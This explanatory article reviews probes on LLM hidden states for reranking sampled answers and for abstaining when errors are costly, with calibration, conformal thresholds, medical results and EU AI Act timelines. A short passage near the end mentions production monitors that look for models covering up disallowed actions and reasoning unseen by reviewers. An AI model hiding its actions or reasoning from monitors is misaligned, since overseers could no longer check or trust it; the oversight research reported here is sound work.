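Labels are cheap when a computer can check the answers. Han and colleagues used web searches to label their training claims at about $6.60 per thousand, so the 1,500 to 4,500 claims for each model cost about $10 to $30. For SWIFT, Guo and colleagues sampled 48,000 solutions per benchmark, which takes as much generation as running best-of-16 on 3,000 questions. A busy service would soon recover that computation. Expert labels can take much longer to collect. If a lawyer needs ten minutes to check each answer, 2,000 labels take about 333 hours.

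Some of this work has to be repeated whenever the model changes. A probe doesn't carry over to an unrelated model, so Ant Group trained separate versions of SingProbe for 29 base models. The old labelled answers can be reused by running them through the new model, but they may not include the kinds of mistakes it makes. Further training of the same model may affect a probe less. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemma 3 12B and then trained the model to make fewer false claims. The probes selected corrections equally well with activations from the original model and from the newly trained one.

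Commercial services that return only text don't provide the hidden states this method needs, as Yao, Feng and Xia acknowledge. The text can instead be run through an open "observer" model to use that model's hidden states, but this adds a forward pass, which took Rathmayr and colleagues 60 to 198 milliseconds per answer on an A100. Using an observer may also be less accurate. On claims by GPT-4o-mini, Han and colleagues' probes reached AUROCs of only 0.625 with a 3-billion-parameter observer and 0.708 with Llama 3.1 405B.

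Even people who run their own models may not be able to read every internal signal. Fast attention programs such as FlashAttention never store the full table of attention weights, so Yu and colleagues' tool can't export them without changes to those programs. This affects methods based on lookback ratios or attention to passages. Hidden states and attention head outputs remain available, so head norms can still be computed.

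### What else could the same budget buy?

Suppose an operator is willing to spend 45.5 trillion operations on a question, as in the example at the start. There are at least four ways to use them:

- 16 answers from the 7-billion-parameter model, with a probe to choose one
- the same 16 answers with a majority vote
- about eight answers from that model, with a text-based verifier of the same size to read and score them
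- one answer from a model with about 90 billion parameters

Voting and best-of-N use the same samples, so *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) assigns them the same amount of compute. Voting needs no labels or activations, so a probe is worthwhile only if it selects better answers, and the evidence for that is mixed. One of the more favourable results comes from *CLUE* (2025), which scores a solution by how close its hidden states are to those of earlier right and wrong solutions. A 1.5-billion-parameter model generated 64 solutions to each problem in a mathematics competition. A vote among all 64 was right on 56.7% of the problems, and a vote among the 16 highest-scoring solutions was right on 70.0%. The competition has only 30 problems, so the difference is four problems.

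Adding more samples to a vote eventually stops helping. If a model's most probable answer is wrong, extra samples make the vote more likely to return that answer. *Best-of-Majority* (2025) proves more generally that even a vote weighted by accurate scores can remain worse than the best possible choice, however many samples it uses.

A verifier that reads text uses more compute per answer but may choose better. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), language models with 20 to 30 billion parameters selected among sampled answers to open-ended questions. The average gain over a single answer was 7.8 points with four samples and 17.2 with 40. The paper doesn't compare this with a probe, so it isn't clear how much of the gain a probe could have achieved with less compute.

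Prasad and colleagues compared a probe with a text-based judge. Gemma corrected or retracted doubtful claims in its own answers, and the system chose among up to 256 attempts per claim. With 256 attempts, choosing by probe succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than having Gemma grade them from 1 to 10. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because they were trained on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also judged the final results, while Gemma had no such training. Gemini with web search would have been a more demanding comparison, but far more expensive. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,818 on probe scores during training and estimated that the same number of judgements by Gemini would have cost $344,064.

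Using a larger model is often the strongest alternative to reranking. Han and colleagues measured 54.1% of the claims in Llama 3.1 8B's biographies as true, compared with 71.4% for the 70-billion-parameter version, which takes about nine times as much compute per token. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, a probe choosing among 1,000 answers raised the accuracy of a similar 8-billion-parameter model by only 3.3 points. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ. It also ignores memory. The weights of a 90-billion-parameter model take about 180 GB instead of 14, more than many machines can hold. Reranking makes most sense for operators who can't run a larger model or who already use the largest one available.

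### Reranking only the doubtful questions

A system can use less compute on average by generating one answer first and sampling more only if the probe's score is low. The example below uses invented numbers for 1,000 questions.

| Policy | Answers written | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer to every question | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best-of-16 for every question | 16,000 | 40 | 10 | 30 |
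| Best-of-16 for the 200 lowest scores | 4,000 | 30 | 4 | 26 |

Reranking only the 200 most doubtful questions keeps 87% of the gain with a quarter of the answers. It also gives the system fewer chances to replace a right answer with a wrong one. To select these questions, the probe only has to recognise which ones are hard.

Bhatnagar and colleagues propose routing earlier, before the model has written anything. Their detector uses the question's hidden states as the model starts its answer, and sends risky questions to a stronger model or a search system. With Qwen-2.5-7B on TriviaQA, the detector's AUROC was 0.873 from the question alone and 0.940 with the answer included. Accuracy rose from 85.7% to 91.6% when the system left out the fifth of questions with the lowest confidence. But another table in the paper gives the model's accuracy on TriviaQA as 56.7%, so the 85.7% is hard to interpret.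 The paper doesn't report the router's accuracy or cost.

Routing by the question alone may work less well for reasoning models. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that linear probes could predict success before generation well enough to support routing, but that their predictions got worse as models reasoned for longer. Waiting for the first answer avoids this problem and adds little computation, because that answer can serve as one of the 16 candidates. LiLaVe does this by voting only when the first solution scores low.

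The threshold should depend on what a correct answer is worth. *Scout Before You Route* (2026) uses probes on a small model, Qwen3-4B, to predict each available model's chance of success p and its cost c, then picks the model with the highest value of

V × p − c,

where V is the value of a correct answer. The same rule could decide when to rerank. Suppose one answer costs 0.1 cents and is right half the time, while best-of-16 costs 1.3 cents and is right 56% of the time. Reranking adds 6 percentage points for 1.2 cents, so it pays only if a correct answer is worth more than 20 cents.

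Reranking can't help if the samples include no right answer, which may be true of the lowest-scoring questions, as was usual for Qwen3-14B on SimpleQA Verified. Such questions should go to a larger model or a search engine instead. This routing misses confident errors, as does retrieval triggered by uncertainty, and Bhatnagar and colleagues say their detector can't recognise errors that come from false training data.

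## How reliable must the ranking be when errors are serious?

A reranker always returns one of its candidates, even when all of them are wrong, as they usually were for Qwen3-14B on SimpleQA Verified. When errors are serious, as with questions about drug doses or court deadlines, a system also needs a rule for when to give no answer. This is called selective prediction, and *Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026) traces it to work by Chow in 1957.

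### When is an answer worth giving?

Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong answer costs L, and abstaining is worth 0. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it is worth on average

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L.

This is above zero when p × (1 + L) is greater than L, so the system should answer only if

p > L / (1 + L).

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good (L = 1), the threshold is 0.5. It rises to 0.9 when the harm is 9 times the benefit (L = 9) and to 0.99 when it is 99 times the benefit (L = 99).

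A reranker can therefore improve accuracy and still select an answer that should be withheld. Suppose a single answer is right 75% of the time and the best of 16 is right 85% of the time. With L = 9, the single answer loses 1.5 on average and the best of 16 loses 0.5. Reranking cuts the loss by two-thirds, but abstaining is still better because it loses nothing.

Abstaining is rarely worth exactly zero. If it is worth a, the threshold becomes (L + a) / (1 + L). With L = 9, if abstaining causes a delay worth −0.5 to the user, the threshold falls to 0.85. If abstaining sends the question to an expert whose answer is worth 0.6 after the fee, the threshold rises to 0.96.

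*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which studies abstention on scientific claims and biomedical questions, measures such a system by its selective risk (the error rate among the answers it gives) and its coverage (the share of cases it answers). Both measures are needed because a system can reach a very low error rate by answering almost nothing. Coverage can also shift between development and use. *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026) set thresholds for biomedical questions on training data and applied them unchanged to new questions, where the share answered could differ from the target. It therefore reports accuracy and coverage together and compares methods at about the same coverage. The result can depend on which coverage level is used. On the logic puzzles in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, the hidden-state probe clearly outperformed surface features at 70%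 coverage, but its advantage was within noise at 95%.

### Why the top score is too high

The rule depends on the probability that the selected answer is right. A score that is perfectly calibrated for single answers doesn't give this probability, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high.

Suppose half the questions are easy, with 90% of sampled answers right, and half are hard, with 30% right. A probe gives each answer either a high or a low score. On easy questions 80% of answers get the high score, and on hard questions 20% do, in both cases regardless of whether the answer is right. Among all answers with the high score, the share that is right is

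0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78.

A probe that scores every answer either 0.78 or 0.42 has zero calibration error if 78% of the high-scoring answers and 42% of the low-scoring answers are correct. In this example, the system samples several answers and returns one with the highest score.

| Answers sampled | Probability reported for a high score | Actual share right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 78% |
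| 2 | 78% | 74% |
| 4 | 78% | 68% |
| 10 | 78% | 62% |

A hard question gets at least one high-scoring answer 20% of the time with one sample and 89% of the time with ten. If the penalty for a wrong answer is 2, the threshold is 0.67. Giving single answers with a high score then gains 0.34 on average, while giving the best of ten with the same score loses 0.15.

An ECE measured on single replies, such as the 0.015 that Xi and colleagues found for their probe on TriviaQA, therefore doesn't apply to an answer chosen as the best of 32. The remedy is to run the whole procedure, including sampling and selection, on labelled questions and calibrate only on the answers it returns. Changing the number of samples requires repeating this.

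It can also help to use one number to choose the answer and another to decide whether to give it. In the example, easy questions have about eight high scores out of ten, and hard ones have about two. A system that answers only when at least six of the ten scores are high would answer 49% of the questions and be right on 90% of those.

Some systems make that decision before writing anything. Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026), in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, trained probes on the hidden states of the question. They labelled each question with the share of ten sampled answers that were wrong, rather than by whether one answer was right. On SQuAD, this raised AUROC for all five models they tested, with gains ranging from less than 0.01 to 0.048.

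The share estimates how likely a randomly sampled answer is to be wrong, which can be very different from the risk for a selected answer. If a model's wrong answers all agree, a majority vote among 15 samples is right 79% of the time when each sample has a 60% chance of being right, but only 21% of the time when that chance is 40%. A system that votes or reranks should therefore train its gate on whether the final choice was right.

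### How many test cases a low error rate needs

Suppose a system answers n independent test questions without a mistake. If its true error rate were e, the chance of this would be (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for e gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Showing that the error rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 questions with no errors, about 475 with one error, or about 630 with two. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 questions with no errors.

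A system with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, would get through 300 cases without an error only 22% of the time. Even at 0.1%, it would fail the test about one time in four. Developers who expect a system to meet the standard only narrowly should plan to test thousands of cases.

Only answered questions count towards the total, so at 20% coverage, getting 300 answers takes 1,500 labelled questions. The cases must also be independent. Ten questions about each of 30 patients provide less evidence than one question about each of 300. The test questions must be separate from those used to choose the threshold, because a threshold chosen because it gave no errors on a set of questions will tend to look better on that set than it is.

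### Thresholds that come with a guarantee

Conformal risk control uses a labelled calibration set to choose a threshold with a proven limit on errors. Each case has a loss of 1 if the system gives a wrong answer, and 0 if it gives a right one or abstains. Raising the threshold can only withhold answers, so it never increases the loss. With n calibration cases and a target α, the method takes the lowest threshold for which

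(wrong answers given + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra 1 in the numerator counts the next case as an error. With 999 cases and a target of 1%, the threshold can let through up to nine wrong answers. The chance that the system answers the next question wrongly is then at most 1%, averaged over possible calibration sets.

This limit is on wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system declines to answer. If the system answers only a tenth of the questions, wrong answers to 1% of all questions could make up 10% of the answers that users see.

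*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) limits the error rate among the answers given. The method uses a calibration set to compute an upper confidence bound on this rate for each threshold, then picks the most permissive threshold whose bound meets the target. For example, the target might be 1%, with one threshold giving one error in 500 answered calibration questions and a looser one giving four in 700. The observed error rates are 0.2% and 0.6%, but the 95% upper bounds are about 0.95% and 1.3%, so only the first threshold qualifies. Trying many thresholds makes it more likely that one qualifies by chance, so the bound has to account for this, or a fresh test set has to confirm the result.

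Both methods work with any score, even a useless one, though a bad score leads to very low coverage. However, they require future cases to resemble the calibration cases, or more precisely, all the cases must have been equally likely to arrive in any order. A new kind of question, an updated model or a changed document collection can break this assumption, and thresholds have failed badly when moved between domains.

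The guarantee also holds only on average across cases. An overall error rate of 1% could mean 0.5% on the common 95% of questions and 10.5% on the rare 5%. In medicine, the rare questions may be the ones where mistakes do the most harm. A hospital that needs a guarantee for rare diseases would need enough calibration cases involving those diseases.

### Stopping when a name looks invented

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect invented names, dates and citations as a model writes them. They also trained small additions to the model's layers, with a penalty that kept its outputs close to the original model's. If any token's score passed a threshold, the system stopped and gave "I don't know" as its answer, which reduced its coverage.

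The table shows results on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, with the threshold at 0.5. Even without the probe, the models declined some questions.

| Model | Coverage, no probe | Accuracy, no probe | Coverage, with probe | Accuracy, with probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.1% | 27.9% | 19.1% | 50.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.1% | 19.7% | 2.2% | 48.8% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 29.5% | 18.6% | 7.6% | 37.6% |
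| Gemma-2-9B | 59.8% | 9.1% | 9.2% | 23.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.4% | 5.5% | 11.2% | 11.3% |

Accuracy on the questions answered at least doubled with four of the five models and rose by four-fifths with Llama-3.3-70B. On 1,000 questions, Llama-3.3-70B would go from 212 right and 549 wrong answers to 96 right and 95 wrong. The probe removed 83% of the wrong answers, but also 55% of the right ones.

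Whether this is good enough depends on L. If a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, the system with the probe roughly breaks even, while the system without it loses heavily. If a wrong answer loses nine times as much, the probe reduces the loss per 1,000 questions from about 4,700 to about 760, but answering no questions would reduce it to zero. A stricter threshold would further raise accuracy but also further reduce coverage. Obeso and colleagues themselves consider the method too unreliable for high-stakes use.

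SimpleQA is deliberately hard, and all five models date from 2024 or January 2025, so a current model would start from a much better position. The labels may also limit what such a probe can achieve. A Claude model with web search marked the invented details in the training data, and a human checker agreed with it on 84% of 50 examples. In a separate test with planted errors, the model found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details. Labels of this quality are good enough to train a useful probe but too inaccurate to confirm an error rate of 1%.

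Stopping at the first suspicious token also penalises long answers. If each harmless token had an independent 0.1% chance of setting off the alarm, an answer of 200 harmless tokens would set it off 18% of the time. The highest of 200 token scores therefore needs its own calibration, as the best of ten scores does.

### When every sample agrees on the wrong answer

Another common basis for abstaining is semantic entropy, which measures how widely a model's sampled answers differ in meaning and is zero when they all agree. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) compared it, on four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, with a probe that uses the model's hidden states for the question to predict whether its answer will be right.

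The better signal depended on the model. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than the probe with Llama (0.884 against 0.813) and Ministral (0.823 against 0.750). The probe was better with Qwen (0.888 against 0.844), and the two tied with Gemma.

With Qwen, many questions had zero entropy, and some of the answers to them were wrong. An entropy threshold can't separate these wrong answers from the correct ones because they all have the same score. Suppose that 60% of questions have zero entropy and 8% of the answers to them are wrong. A system that relies on entropy can't get its error rate below 8% without abstaining on every question. The probe's scores did vary among the zero-entropy questions, and the wrong answers often got a higher risk score.

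Phillips and colleagues then set target error rates between 5% and 30%. For each target, they chose the most permissive threshold that met it on a calibration set and measured the error rate on new questions. With Ministral on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, the entropy methods couldn't get the error rate below 15% at any useful coverage, and at strict targets their actual error rates were well above the target. Combining entropy with the probe brought the error rates much closer to the targets.

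Two features of the experiment make the entropy methods look somewhat worse than they are. The thresholds were set without a confidence bound, so they had no margin for chance. And when a system abstained on every question, Phillips and colleagues assigned it the model's ordinary error rate, although it had given no wrong answers. Adding the probe to semantic entropy didn't reliably bring error rates closer to their targets on MedicalQA, the hardest of the three datasets. The strictest target was a 5% error rate, which is too lenient if a wrong answer does more than 19 times as much harm as a right one does good.

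### Medical questions

*Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on about 21,000 medical questions from four datasets, using three older medical models and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The probes read a layer's neurons at the point where the answer begins and had AUROCs between 0.77 and 0.86.

The paper reports the share of flagged answers that were wrong when the probe caught a given share of all errors. Together with the models' overall error rates, these numbers determine accuracy and coverage. The table shows both for probes set to catch 90% of errors. The last column is a control, calculated from the paper's error counts. It shows the accuracy at the same coverage if questions were chosen only by dataset, easiest first.

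| Model | Accuracy, all questions | Coverage with probe | Accuracy with probe | Accuracy by dataset alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 55% | 37% | 88% | 80% |
| Meditron-7B | 44% | 32% | 83% | 81% |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 43% | 30% | 81% | 81% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 79% | 55% | 96% | 86% |

For Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, the probe does barely better than the rule. As with the three tasks in RAGTruth, recognising which dataset a question comes from is enough to predict many of the errors. Meditron got 74% of the questions from US medical licensing exams wrong, but only 5% of the automatically generated questions about research abstracts. When Vankadaru and colleagues trained and tested a probe for Meditron on the exam questions alone, its AUROC was 0.58, compared with 0.80 for all datasets together. A hospital whose questions all resemble exam questions would get an AUROC close to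 0.58.

Llama's probe is much better than the rule, with an AUROC of 0.79 on the exam questions alone. For L = 9, the threshold of 0.9 applies to each answer, so some answers may fall below it even though the probe's average accuracy is 96%. When the probe catches 80% of errors, Llama answers 65% of the questions with an accuracy of 94%. Catching 90% means withholding a further 10% of the questions, and only 79% of the answers to those were right. With L = 9, the system should withhold them even though the average was already above 0.9. With L = 99, even the remaining answers are too inaccurate on average.

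Vankadaru and colleagues also tried to prevent errors by changing the activations. Altering the neurons most associated with errors changed the models' outputs about as much as altering random neurons, and none of the 16 combinations of model and dataset showed a significant benefit. Some tests had fewer than 50 errors, and all changed only one layer, so other interventions may work. For now, the evidence favours using such a signal to withhold an answer or call in a person rather than to repair it.

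For longer medical answers, the best evidence comes from Obeso and colleagues' probes, which they tested on HealthBench, a set of medical prompts left out of training. With Llama-3.3-70B, the probe caught 71% of the invented details and wrongly flagged 10% of the sound ones. If ten of an answer's 100 details were invented, the probe would catch about seven of them and also flag nine sound ones. A doctor who trusted the 84 unflagged details would be wrong about three of them, or about 3.6%.

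These medical results concern detecting errors or declining to answer, not choosing among several answers. A brief search of research on medical abstention found no clinical test of reranking by internal signals, though a wider search might find one. Such a test should apply the same kind of rule for declining to answer to a single answer, a majority vote and a reranked answer, and compare their error rates at equal coverage. It could also include a system that answers only when the probe and the vote agree. That system would abstain in cases like those where Orgad and colleagues' probe overruled a correct majority.

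### What a reviewer could read

When a system withholds an answer, a person may have to decide what to do with it. That reviewer cannot tell from a probe's score of 0.62 why the answer is in doubt. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, introduced natural language autoencoders, which translate an activation into a written description. One copy of the model writes the description and another tries to rebuild the activation from it. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not explicitly reward faithful explanation, so a description could read well and still mislead the reviewer.

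*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The monitors look for misaligned behaviour, such as attempts to cover up disallowed actions, rather than factual errors. Internal checks are still becoming more necessary, because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. A reviewer who can read only the written reasoning may miss the step that went wrong.

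### What regulators ask about accuracy

The 2024 text of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, but it doesn't specify a percentage. In the instructions for use, providers must state the level of accuracy and how they measured it. Its list of high-risk uses includes tools that help judges research the law, and a separate high-risk category covers AI built into regulated products, including medical devices.

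Amendments in 2026 postponed these duties. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* briefing of October 2026, the rules for the listed uses will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products from 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European Commission requested them in 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management, and the rest were still in development.

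Until the other standards appear, providers have no harmonised standard for measuring accuracy when a system can abstain. From the same medical test, a provider could report that Llama-3.1-8B is 79% accurate or 96% accurate. The 96% figure would be of little use to a hospital that didn't also know the mix of questions and that the model answered 55% of them.
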